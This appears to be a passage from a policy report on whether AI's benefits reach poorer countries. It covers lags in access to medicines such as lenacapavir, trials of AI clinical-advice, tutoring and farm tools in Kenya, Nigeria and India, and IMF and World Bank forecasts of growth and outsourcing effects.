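In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could control HIV. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year. But the treatment cost more than $10,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa, where few could afford it. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year, which was still too much for most patients and health ministries. In 2003 only about 100,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it.

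The number of people taking HIV drugs rose quickly once donors paid for them. Governments and foundations set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States started its own HIV programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. More than 30 million people now take the drugs. But worldwide deaths from AIDS did not peak until 2004, eight years after the treatment was known to work.

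COVID-19 vaccines crossed borders much faster. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and the first doses from COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, reached Ghana in February 2021. The adoption lag was under three months, but there were far too few doses. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance, and India, a major manufacturer, held back exports during its own outbreak that spring. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

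*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. It fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran the model again without vaccines. About 7.4 million of the prevented deaths, or 37 percent, were in countries eligible for COVAX's subsidised doses, which have about half of the world's people. Their share was lower partly because their populations are younger. An estimated 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021. The estimates are least certain for the poorest countries, because many of them do not record most deaths.

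### Why lenacapavir arrived quickly

Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all HIV infections. The FDA approved it for this use in June 2025. Zambia and Eswatini received their first doses that November, according to CSIS's *The Lenacapavir Partnership and the Evolution of U.S. Foreign Assistance*. They launched it on 1 December, becoming the second and third countries to offer it for prevention, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026). The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, 17 months after the original approval.

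The manufacturer, Gilead, prepared for generics unusually early. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that it signed royalty-free licences with six generic companies eight months before the FDA's decision. Those companies could develop their versions while Gilead was waiting for approval. The licences cover 120 countries, where the injections should cost $40 per person per year, compared with Gilead's American list price of about $28,000.

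Low prices depended on large orders. The Global Fund and PEPFAR jointly promised to buy enough lenacapavir for two million people, and in April 2026 they raised the goal to three million through 2028. All orders go through a single Global Fund platform, according to CHAI's *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026). A manufacturer with one large, reliable buyer can build capacity with less risk than one that has to guess what a dozen health ministries will order.

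Donors also paid to speed up the stages in between. Unitaid, a global health agency, funded the talks with the Indian company Dr. Reddy's that helped secure the $40 price. It also funded work at the World Health Organization on guidelines, quality checks and a procedure that makes national registration faster. All of this would still have been needed if discovery had been faster.

The supply is still small. By mid-2026, nine African countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14 percent of their plan for the year, and nearly 66,000 people had started on the drug, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*. Eswatini had to reserve 10,000 doses for people already taking it, leaving fewer for new patients. In Mozambique, fewer people started the drug because clinics ran short of it and of supplies for the blood test patients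 need first. UNAIDS (2026), the United Nations agency for HIV, says at least 20 million people need preventive HIV drugs by 2030. The donors' commitment would cover 15 percent of them.

This has not become the normal route for new medicines either. CHAI reports that none of the next long-acting HIV prevention products has a generic licence yet. The Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates such licences with drug companies, concluded six between 2023 and 2025, according to its annual report, *From Innovation to Access*, while the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. HIV has also had two decades of organised donor funding, which cancer and heart disease in poor countries lack.

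### What faster discovery is worth abroad

Suppose a drug would take five years to discover without AI and another eight to test and approve. Patients in the producer country would get it after 13 years. If registration and purchase in a poorer country take ten more years, patients there would get it after 23. Now suppose AI cuts discovery from five years to two. Patients in the producer country would get the drug after 10 years and those in the poorer country after 20. Both groups would get it three years sooner, but patients in the poorer country would still wait ten years longer than those in the producer country.

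If the drug would save 10,000 lives a year in the poorer country, getting it three years sooner because of AI would save 30,000 lives there. Cutting the wait from ten years to two would save 80,000, whether or not AI had helped to find the drug. A country that had both improvements would get the drug eleven years sooner.

The faster discovery benefits patients abroad but doesn't improve the offset. With a ten-year lag, the offset stays at 74 percent, or at 37 percent if only half as many patients abroad can get the drug.

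Three years is also the most that patients abroad can gain from this change. If AI doubles the number of new drugs but a health ministry can still assess and pay for only a few each year, drugs will wait longer for a decision, which uses up some of the time saved in the laboratory. Medical advice from AI avoids some of these steps but faces different obstacles in clinics.

### Knowledge that lasts

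The most hopeful view of AI-aided medicine rests on the fact that a drug has to be discovered only once. After its patent expires, manufacturers compete and the price falls towards the cost of production. HIV treatment that once cost more than $10,000 a year now costs under $50 in many poor countries. A child born in Malawi in 2060 could benefit from a drug that AI helps to find in 2027, as could that child's grandchildren. Compared with benefits that last for generations, a ten-year delay in access may seem minor.

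How minor this loss is depends on the discount rate. At 1 percent a year instead of 3, a benefit that arrives ten years late keeps about 91 percent of its value. Someone who gave future patients the same weight as present ones would discount the benefit only for the chance that a catastrophe came first. For lasting knowledge, the offset could therefore be nearly complete if people abroad eventually used the drug as much as people at home.

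In Cockburn and colleagues' data, more than half of the possible launches had not happened after twenty years, by which time many of the original patents would have expired. A drug that is cheap to make can still be unavailable if no company finds it worthwhile to register and distribute it. Some knowledge also loses its value, for example when malaria parasites or bacteria become resistant to a drug.

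The permanence of a drug's benefits is also a limited argument for speed. If frontier AI advanced a year more slowly, a drug that depended on it would arrive a year later. Patients would go without it for that year, which could mean many deaths, but later generations would still have it. They would lose it only if there were a catastrophe or a decision never to build the technology.

### Diseases of poor countries

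Medicines could offset much more of the exported risk if AI were used to research diseases that are rare in producer countries. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa and very few in the United States. A new malaria drug would therefore have a benefit ratio far above the required 23, even with a ten-year lag and low use.

The leading AI candidates treat psoriasis and lung scarring, which affect many people in countries that can pay high prices. This is the usual pattern in the drug industry, where companies have little reason to work on diseases whose patients are nearly all poor. AI could weaken this pattern by making discovery cheaper, but trials are a large part of the cost. Suppose a new drug costs $400 million to discover and $600 million to test. If AI cuts discovery costs by three quarters, the total falls from $1 billion to $700 million. A drug with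 expected sales of $800 million would then be worth developing, but one with expected sales of $50 million still would not.

Charities and governments might respond more, since they do not need to make a profit. In the same example, a foundation with a fixed budget could pay for 43 percent more drugs than before. Researchers can also use AlphaFold's free database of predicted protein structures, which includes proteins from the parasites that cause several neglected diseases. Governments can also reward companies for this work. The United States offers a voucher to a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease. The company can sell the voucher or use it to get a faster review of another drug.

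Lenacapavir did not need such a reward, because HIV is common enough in rich countries to make drugs for it very profitable. Gilead's HIV products brought in $6.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Gilead continues to rake in huge profits*, which accuses the company of keeping the drug out of reach of millions. Sales in rich countries paid for the research, and licences then extended the drug to poorer ones. A malaria drug has no such market, so a donor or government would have to pay for the trials as well as the doses.

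## Expert advice from AI in clinics, schools and farms

AI advice can skip most of the steps that delay new medicines because a phone can deliver it. Many places with phones have very few experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. In Nigeria, one public farm adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank.

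People in poor countries use AI less, so they would need to benefit more from each use to make up for it. Advice is a good candidate for that extra benefit, because AI may provide the only opinion for a patient without a good doctor, rather than a second opinion.

AI advice may help less where people lack the means to follow it, such as a drug that is in stock or money for fertiliser, or the knowledge to reject bad advice. That knowledge is scarce in the same places as experts.

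### How a small AI service works

The World Bank's small AI comes in several forms. A model with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. One with up to 100 billion needs a server, and anything larger needs a data centre. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, runs offline on a phone and is more accurate than agricultural extension officers. Ask Viamo Anything answers questions over an ordinary voice call, so people don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

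A typical farm advice service first turns the farmer's spoken question into text and translates it if necessary. It then looks up local information, such as the weather forecast, soil records and approved guidance on pests, a step engineers call retrieval. A language model uses the question and this information to write an answer, which other software reads aloud. Retrieval matters because advice that is sound in Kenya's Great Rift Valley may be harmful on the plains of Bihar in India, and a model without local information may give the same answer in both places.

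In tests for community health workers in Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* found that models performed only modestly worse when the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Sound quality can be a bigger problem than language. In another Rwandan study, which the World Bank describes, researchers recorded consultations so that a model could decide which patients to refer, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

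In most services, a person still decides what to do with the AI's advice. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest while an AI tool was checking her work. She told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. As the officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a critical concern. The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when the officer asked. Penda then redesigned the tool to give feedback automatically at key moments. In a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics,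 *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the new version.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether AI Consult helped patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or a serious mistake such as a missed diagnosis.

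Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences in failure rates between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore does not establish whether the tool helped patients. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures, which did not happen, but too small to reliably detect a modest benefit.

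Even a modest benefit would be good value, because the model cost only 4 cents per patient. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or about $8 in model fees for each failure avoided. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost. These figures exclude the cost of the electronic record system that the tool depends on.

Clinical officers in the trial also left much good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of those cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28 percent. A more capable model would not have helped much when officers ignored a correct warning.

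Penda regularly audits its clinics and gives its staff feedback, so there may have been less room for improvement than in an ordinary public clinic. The benefits could be larger where care is worse, if staff have the computers and records needed to use the tool.

### Too many tests in Kano

The clearest benefit in the Kenyan trial was in the officers' notes. Experts who read the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan if the officer had used AI. But a reviewer who sees only the notes cannot know what the officer failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

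The study covered 660 visits. In each, a community health worker saw the patient first, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan. For 491 visits, the physician saw the two versions in random order, without being told which was which.

The health workers changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and reported that the advice helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the share was only about 1 percentage point lower after the AI's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans did omit slightly fewer necessary medicines.

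The tool also led health workers to order more laboratory tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful, about 10 per 100 patients, up from 8. They ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and the extra tests did not detect significantly more cases.

One possible explanation is that the model had learned medicine as practised in rich countries, where laboratory tests are easy to get. Agweyu and colleagues raise the general concern that models trained mostly on data from rich health systems may work badly in poorer ones. But the Kano study did not test this explanation, and its researchers had written the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing. The World Bank suggests that the model lacked information about local and seasonal disease. Missing information was probably part of the problem, since the advice improved when the researchers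 gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded. Even then, the advice closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The health workers were supposed to filter out bad advice, but they could not do this well. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance.

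Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in the AI-assisted plans 16 percentage points less often than in the others. The physicians who had examined the patients found no significant difference. The academic doctors may have been right about some cases, particularly high blood pressure, where they valued early treatment more. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat better notes in Kenya as proof of better care.

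Few studies measure how AI affects patients or care in poor settings. The World Bank reports a search of more than 280,000 scientific papers that found nearly 10,000 on AI-based health interventions. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care in a poor setting with real patients and the staff who would use it, and only 17 of the 57, or 0.2 percent of the nearly 10,000, measured its effect on health, care or costs. The count of 17 excludes studies from well-resourced hospitals, so it shows how little evidence there is for poor countries, not for medical AI in general.

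### Screening for tuberculosis and eye disease

AI has a better record in reading medical images, which is a narrower task. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, though doctors can cure it if they find it in time. Where there is no radiologist, software can flag suspicious chest X-rays, and a laboratory test is then used to confirm the diagnosis. The World Health Organization endorsed this method in 2021, and by 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. A trial in Malawi found that computer-aided screening helped patients start treatment.

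The cost depends on how many healthy people the software flags. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have tuberculosis, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags a fifth of the other 990. The clinic then has to test 207 people to find nine cases. That may be good value only where tuberculosis is common and tests are cheap.

Whether the software is worth its cost also depends on what it replaces. An Indian government assessment in Maharashtra found that one product, qXR, was more accurate and cheaper than having radiologists read the X-rays. At lung health camps in Nigeria, health workers were already asking people about their symptoms. Adding portable X-ray machines and AI found only eight more cases, and the machines and software licences made screening much more expensive.

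AI screening for eye damage caused by diabetes has also gone well in some places. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screened 39.5 percent more patients per day. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30 percent more likely to go to their follow-up appointment than those who waited for a person to grade the image. But elsewhere, a similar tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in the clinic was unlike that in its training images.

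### Tutoring after school

Students usually learn much more with a private tutor than in a large class, but few school systems can afford tutors. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could do part of a tutor's job at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, students about 15 years old could attend two 90-minute sessions a week after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers gave them initial prompts and kept them on task.

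A lottery decided which of the 1,328 volunteers could attend. Those who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also did better in their ordinary end-of-year English exam. The often-quoted effect of 0.31 is based on a score that includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the other students had less chance to learn.

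De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with one and a half years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. That figure is high partly because students there tend to learn little in a year. The pilot cost about $48 per student, and the researchers estimate that adding another student would cost $9.

These results probably overstate what a typical school could expect. Only 64 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test. The effect stayed positive after statistical corrections for the missing students, but it fell by half when the researchers left out the largest school. The lottery losers had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from 18 hours of supervised study. But a few of them attended the sessions anyway, which would make the measured effect too small.

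Students with better grades and from richer families gained more. Many of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before and spent some of their time learning how. The programme helped nearly everyone but may have widened the gap between students.

The World Bank combined results from six studies of AI tutoring in five countries and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations. The ten American estimates average about 0.14, while the three from Ghana and Nigeria average 0.29. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI advice helps more where teachers are scarce, but it is weak because the programmes were very different and several estimates come from the same students. A given gain in learning also adds less to income where wages are lower.

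Students can also use a chatbot to avoid learning. In a Turkish experiment, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards reduced this harm.

### Advice for farmers and business owners

Farm advice can cost far less by phone than in person. In-person visits cost about $30 to $35 per farmer a year, group video sessions about $3.50, and automated phone advice as little as 15 cents. One such phone service, Ama Krushi, began in the Indian state of Odisha in 2018. In a randomised evaluation published in 2025, it improved harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service added AI only later, so timely phone advice may account for much of the benefit, whether or not it uses AI.

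The largest gains reported for AI farm advice come from weaker studies. Virtual Agronomist, which operates in seven African countries, reports that its users harvest 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who do not use it, but farmers who sign up may already be more skilled or better able to afford fertiliser. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose by 38 percent when a programme for more than 50,000 farmers replaced standard fertiliser advice with recommendations for each plot.

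Farmers can get AI-based weather forecasts without talking to a chatbot. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages forecasting when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts drew on specialised weather models, including Google's NeuralGCM, which is free to download. In an earlier trial in the state of Telangana, farmers who received a reliable monsoon forecast early changed how much they planted, although that forecast did not come from these models.

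Advice about running a business has had more mixed effects. In an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners, Otis and colleagues tested an adviser based on GPT-4 that owners could use through WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to revenue or profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15 to 20 percent, while those who had been struggling did around 10 percent worse. Both groups used the adviser, so lack of access does not explain the difference. Like the health workers in Kano, the weaker owners may have found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

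If that pattern is common, a shortage of expertise is a poor predictor of how much AI advice will help. A tool that works by itself, such as an X-ray reader, can do the most good where there are no experts, but a tool that offers suggestions may do the most good for people who already know a fair amount.

### From a pilot to a national service

A pilot usually has advantages that a national programme lacks. The Nigerian tutoring trial took place only in schools with computer labs, and trained monitors visited the sessions. Even there, power cuts and lost connections were common. De Simone and colleagues note that the effects of education programmes typically shrink as the programmes grow.

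Governments then have to buy the service, and many lack the staff to check a seller's claims. The World Bank warns that companies use free pilots and exclusive contracts to make customers dependent. AI companies currently charge less than their costs to win customers, so prices could rise later. A government can protect itself by securing the right to move its data to another supplier, but old procurement rules often don't provide for this.

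The work continues after the purchase. Suppliers update their models, and each new version needs testing because it may behave differently from the one that passed. Staff leave, and their replacements need training. Local data need updating too, because a farm service without current records of its farmers and their crops can offer little more than a general bulletin. A tool that works can also shift the shortage to another part of the service. If screening finds twice as many people with tuberculosis, clinics need twice as many laboratory tests and courses of treatment.

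Ama Krushi, a service in Odisha, shows that a government can take over and run a farm advice service. The organisation that built it agreed from the start to hand it over to the state. The state took full control in 2022, when the service had about 3 million farmers, and now runs it as Krushi Samruddhi for more than 7 million. The service had a simple product, a very low cost per farmer and a public owner before it grew to that size.

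Few of the other services with strong evidence have grown as large, and some of the largest have little evidence that AI made the difference:

| Service | Reach | Evidence of benefit | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts, India | About 38 million farmers | Indirect, from a trial of another forecast | Specialised weather models, some free to download |
| Krushi Samruddhi, India | More than 7 million farmers | Randomised evaluation: better harvests | Phone advice, with AI added later |
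| PROMPTS, Kenya | More than 3 million enrolled | Trial at 40 facilities: mothers knew more and sought care more often | Open-weight model adapted to Swahili |
| Virtual Agronomist, Africa | 200,000 plots in its first year | Comparison with neighbours only | AI model with plot-level data |
| Tuberculosis screening | Several countries | Accuracy tests and a trial in Malawi | Specialised image models |
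| AI Consult, Kenya | 16 clinics in the trial | Better notes, effect on patients unclear | GPT-4o |
| After-school tutoring, Nigeria | 657 students offered places | Randomised trial: better English | GPT-4 |
| Rori, Ghana | Trial in schools | Randomised trial: about a year's extra progress in mathematics | Scripted lessons plus a large cloud model |

These reach figures count enrolments or messages sent, not people who acted on the advice. The PROMPTS trial tested a whole messaging service for new and expectant mothers, so it does not show how much the language model contributed.

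### How advanced the models had to be

None of these services needed the strongest AI available in late 2026. The image and weather models are each specialised for one job. PROMPTS runs on an adapted version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model. The tutoring and clinic trials used general-purpose models from a leading company, OpenAI, but those models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had stronger models before the Kenyan trial ended.

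Past progress at the frontier made some of this possible. According to the World Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, so what once needed a data centre could run on a phone two years later. General-purpose models also suit poor clinics because they don't have to be trained on the clinics' own records. Many frontline health workers keep no records that could train a specialised model, as *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) explains.

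Better models could still improve the advice. o3 scored twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-4o, on a health test designed by OpenAI, and a model that understands local languages and diseases better might avoid some of the mistakes in Kano. But OpenAI describes a gap between what models can do in health care and how people use them. At Penda, officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, so training officers better and improving how warnings were presented could have brought benefits without a new model.

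## Growth, profits and lost export work

In the Kenyan clinic trial, the AI model cost 4 cents per patient. That money went to an American company, while any improvement in patients' health stayed in Kenya. In other sales of AI abroad, too, the price goes to the producer country and the benefit stays where the user lives. How much recipient countries gain overall depends on how much that benefit exceeds the price, and on what they lose as AI spreads, such as contracts to run call centres.

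### Who keeps the gain from an innovation

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American firms captured only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Prices fell nearly as fast as costs, which suggests that firms passed on most of the savings from better technology. A firm typically kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, but that profit shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up, so about half of it was gone after three years.

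Nordhaus did not ask where the other 98 percent went. Much of it probably stayed in the United States, because most customers of American firms are American. *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1995) addresses this more directly, using data on 22 mostly rich countries from 1971 to 1990. It found that research in the seven largest industrial economies also raised productivity in their trading partners, which received about a quarter of the total benefit.

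With a quarter of the benefits going abroad and three quarters staying at home, the ratio of foreign to domestic benefits is one third. If harm is proportional to income, the United States needs a ratio of 2.85 for a full offset, so the offset would be only 12 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because Coe and Helpman left out most countries and counted productivity gains but not consumers' gains from new products.

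For most countries, foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth, according to Keller's review *International Technology Diffusion* (2004). This is compatible with Coe and Helpman's result, because a small country does little research of its own and so gets nearly all its progress from abroad, but its gain can still be small compared with what the innovating country keeps. Keller also found in *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion* (2002) that the effect of foreign research on productivity halved with every 1,200 kilometres of distance, though distance mattered less over time. Distance should matter even less for a service delivered over the internet.

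Free digital services are the most encouraging precedent. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) ran choice experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries to estimate how much money would compensate them for losing services such as search engines and social networks. Ten popular services were worth more than $2.5 trillion a year to their users, or about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP. Relative to income, people in poorer countries gained more than people in richer ones. If AI followed the same pattern, its benefit to users would fully meet the income-based standard. But most of the 13 countries were rich, several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns some of the services, and the estimates cover only people who were online.

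### Whether AI will be as cheap

Serving one more person costs a search engine almost nothing, and advertisers cover that cost. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour uses a noticeable amount of computing power, so developers have a reason to give free users weaker models or strict limits. The people who cannot pay are mostly in poorer countries.

AI companies may also keep their market power for longer than Nordhaus's firms did. The World Bank describes a feedback loop in which use of a model produces data that improve it, and the better model attracts more users. A business that has built its operations around one supplier finds it expensive to switch. A company that owns the chips, the data centres and the model can refuse to sell to competitors or charge them more, so a newcomer has to enter several markets at once.

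So far, competition has been stronger than these forces. The price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An advantage that disappears in months earns less than the ones Nordhaus studied, which took about three years to lose half their profit. But this competition could end, because it depends on investors who accept losses and on a few companies that give away expensive models. Meta, once a leading supplier of open models, recently released Muse Spark as a closed model.

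Suppose that a monopolist charges everyone the same price, demand falls in a straight line as that price rises, and each unit costs the same to supply. In this simplest textbook case, the monopolist takes half of the possible gain as profit and users keep a quarter. The last quarter is lost because some people would pay what the service costs to supply but not the monopoly price. A supplier that charged less in poorer countries would reach more people there, but it could also capture more of their gain.

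### Forecasts of growth by country group

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise output in each part of the world over ten years. Their work is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, and it starts from three features of each country:

- exposure, the share of workers in occupations that AI can affect;
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation;
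- access to AI technology, which the main forecast assumes is the same everywhere.

They multiplied the three, scaled the result to an assumed productivity gain, and put it into the IMF's model of the world economy. In construction and most services, for example, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, while preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35. The products are 0.52 and 0.16, so the model gives these sectors in low-income countries slightly less than a third of the American productivity gain.

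Output differs less than that, presumably because trade and investment spread some of the gain. The last column compares each group's gain in the high scenario with the American one:

| Country group | Rise in GDP after ten years, high scenario | Low scenario | Percentage of the American gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | 100 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 87 |
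| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 81 |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 65 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 59 |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% | 56 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 50 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% | 41 |

The last column is also each group's offset if the United States is the only producer and harm is proportional to income. The same is true if harm is equal per person, as long as a 1 percent rise in income counts the same for everyone. The average gain outside the United States, weighted by output, is 3.8 percent, which makes the overall offset about 70 percent. The low-income group contains only eight countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh, so most of the poorest countries are in the bottom row.

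Two estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over the next ten years, both discussed by Cerutti and colleagues, differ by a factor of ten. Each is the share of tasks that AI takes on, multiplied by the labour cost it saves on them and by labour's share of all costs, which is a little under 60 percent. Daron Acemoglu assumes 4.6 percent of tasks and a saving of 27 percent, which gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30 percent of tasks and a saving of 40 percent, which gives 6.8 percent. Acemoglu's share of tasks is probably too low, because it is based on a study of what language models could do in 2023, and models have improved a lot since then.

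The disagreement matters less for the offset than for growth. The high scenario is three times the low one in nearly every group, so the ratios between countries hardly change.

Access to AI and preparedness for it affect the size of these gains. When Cerutti and colleagues halved the productivity gain in emerging and low-income countries other than China, to represent restricted access to AI, output there rose by about 1 percentage point less. The American gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries. In another scenario, every emerging and low-income country became as well prepared as the best-prepared country in its group. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, partly because farming and manual work remained less exposed to AI.

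The study also leaves out some ways money moves between countries. In its model, productivity rises in each region without any fee to a foreign supplier of AI, and no companies are foreign-owned. The model has no unemployment either, and it does not follow workers after AI replaces them. If these omitted factors hurt poorer countries more than richer ones, the 70 percent figure is too high.

The World Bank expects a wider gap. Without AI, it forecasts that potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, will average 1.2 percent a year in advanced economies and 4.1 percent in developing ones in the 2020s. In its most optimistic AI scenario, the rates rise to 3.6 and 4.9 percent, a gain of 2.4 percentage points for advanced economies and 0.8 for developing ones. With the decade more than half over, 3.6 percent looks out of reach for advanced economies. The World Bank attributes two thirds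 of the difference in productivity gains to lower adoption and one third to lower exposure.

A Bank for International Settlements study, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), covers 56 economies and 16 industries. It finds that AI helps most in industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour and in countries that are ready to adopt it. Both conditions favour advanced economies in the short run.

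Trade could spread the gains further. The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 and trade by nearly 40 percent, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). AI can translate contracts, speed up customs checks and help small firms find foreign buyers. The lower costs should matter most to firms that find exporting too expensive, many of them in poorer countries.

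Researchers have already measured productivity gains from AI in some rich recipient countries. In a study of 12,000 European firms that the World Bank cites, adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. Evidence from poorer countries is thinner, but in World Bank surveys, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their productivity by 11 percent within three years in the most likely case, compared with 7 percent among American firms.

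### Jobs that AI could replace or improve

Generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank (2026). It could make another 16.2 percent of jobs more productive in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in high-income ones. On these figures, developing countries could see productivity gains in nearly as large a share of jobs as rich countries, while losing a much smaller share to automation.

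The shares measure what AI could do with current tasks, not how employers will use it. A job that AI could improve won't change if the employer has no computer. The World Bank points out that an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although exposure to AI is only three times as high.

The shares are also relevant to whether recipients gain from faster progress at the frontier. The World Bank projects that AI will affect 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if it advances at a moderate pace, and more than 50 percent if it learns to do routine manual work. The Bank still concludes that adoption matters more than technical progress, because fast adoption would multiply use by nearly 20, while fast technical progress would multiply exposure by only four.

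That comparison is misleading, since use grows more than tenfold even in the slower adoption scenario. The faster scenario has a little less than twice as much use as the slower one, and a little more than twice the share of exposed jobs. Faster progress at the AI frontier could therefore matter a good deal to poor countries, mainly by extending AI to farming and manufacturing. It would also extend AI to factories in rich countries, and those countries might then buy less from abroad.

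### Call centres and other outsourced work

Counts of exposed jobs are done country by country, so they miss some losses. When an American bank automates its customer service, the jobs lost may be in Manila.

Call centres, customer support and data processing have helped India, the Philippines and other countries create jobs and grow, according to the World Bank. As AI gets better at this work, companies in rich countries may need fewer people overseas to do it.

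The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI reduces outsourcing to developing countries. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to these countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But some studies find no effect, and others find that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive. For example, a call-center worker in Cebu who handles twice as many calls with AI costs the client less per call, so the client may send more calls there.

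Firms in South Asia advertised 1.6 percent fewer jobs after the release of ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The drop was larger among multinationals and firms with foreign customers. Monthly postings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

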